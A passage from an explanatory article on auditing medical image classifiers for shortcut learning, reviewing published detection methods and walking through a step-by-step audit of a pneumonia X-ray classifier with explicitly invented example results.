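The more strongly a disease classifier encoded race, the more unequal its performance was, even though nobody had located the cue. The researchers also found networks that were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

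They conclude that the acne classifier's problem was probably not a shortcut, even though it encoded age strongly and its performance varied by up to 53% per decade. But the acne result leaves the question open, because the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut for pleural effusion. The main difference is that the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

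ShorT tests a way of training a classifier, so it doesn't measure how much one finished network relies on the attribute. *DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, 2024) offers a check that needs only the finished network and labels for the attribute. Its score combines how well a linear model can predict the attribute from the network's last features with how closely the direction of that prediction aligns with the direction that determines the network's answer. In a network that identified chronic alcohol users from brain scans, sex scored 0.35. The researchers acknowledge that a high score can also indicate a legitimate cue. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) combines several tests of internal features in one framework.

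### Clean data for comparison

An auditor who has training data without the confounder can compare the internal layers of two networks. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) used prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. An easy shortcut should make the answer settle sooner. A follow-up, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025), attached small classifiers to several layers of networks that detect a collapsed lung, and measured how far the classifiers' outputs were from 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty.

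A network trained with faint noise as a shortcut was extremely overconfident in its earliest layers compared with one trained on clean images. When the shortcut was a small square, most of the overconfidence appeared only in later layers. The method can therefore reveal a cue that has no particular location in the image. However, the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that the 2024 study used only artificial shortcuts and that the method always needs a dataset without shortcuts.

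### An audit of one pneumonia classifier

Suppose an auditor receives a pneumonia classifier that was trained on X-rays from two hospitals and has an AUC of 0.92 on new images from those hospitals. The auditor has records of the hospital, scanner, X-ray direction, and patient's age and sex for each image, and the developer is willing to retrain the classifier. The results below are invented to show how one step can determine the next.

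1. Predict pneumonia from the records alone. This takes minutes and gives an AUC of 0.84, so the records contain strong potential shortcuts. A heatmap adds nothing here, because the auditor hasn't used the classifier yet.

2. Test the classifier on matched images. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.79, and matching for the hospital alone causes most of the fall. The auditor now has good reason to suspect cues to the hospital, whatever the heatmaps look like.

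3. Compute heatmaps for confident predictions from each hospital, including wrong ones, and group similar maps. Here heatmaps save effort. Two hospitals can differ in dozens of ways, and testing each would take a long time. SHAP is a sensible choice because it did well on tags in earlier tests. One group of maps highlights a tag near the shoulder.

4. Edit the tag. Pasting it onto untagged X-rays raises the average predicted risk from 0.20 to 0.45, while a plain patch of the same size and brightness raises it only to 0.22. The classifier relies on the tag, and more heatmaps would not make this any more certain.

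5. Cover the tag in every image and repeat the matched test. The AUC is now 0.87 on ordinary images and 0.79 on matched ones. The remaining gap suggests that the tag was not the only cue to the hospital. Someone who had stopped at the heatmap would have missed this.

6. Hide the lungs, then restore them and change the brightness, noise, compression and resolution of whole images, one at a time. Adjusting the brightness of one hospital's images to match the other's changes the average predicted risk by 0.15. The auditor can skip the heatmaps for this step.

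7. Compare error rates by age and sex among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. If they differ, ShorT can test whether a shortcut contributes to the difference. A heatmap that highlights the lungs would not settle the matter.

8. Use a generator if the classifier still makes errors that nobody can explain. Radiologists should check the edited images, and the auditor should also send some X-rays through the generator without requesting a change.

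9. Ask the developer to remove the tags, standardise the brightness and retrain the network, then repeat steps 2, 4 and 6. New heatmaps can quickly reveal whether another object has taken the place of the tag, but only the repeated measurements can show whether the network still relies on brightness.
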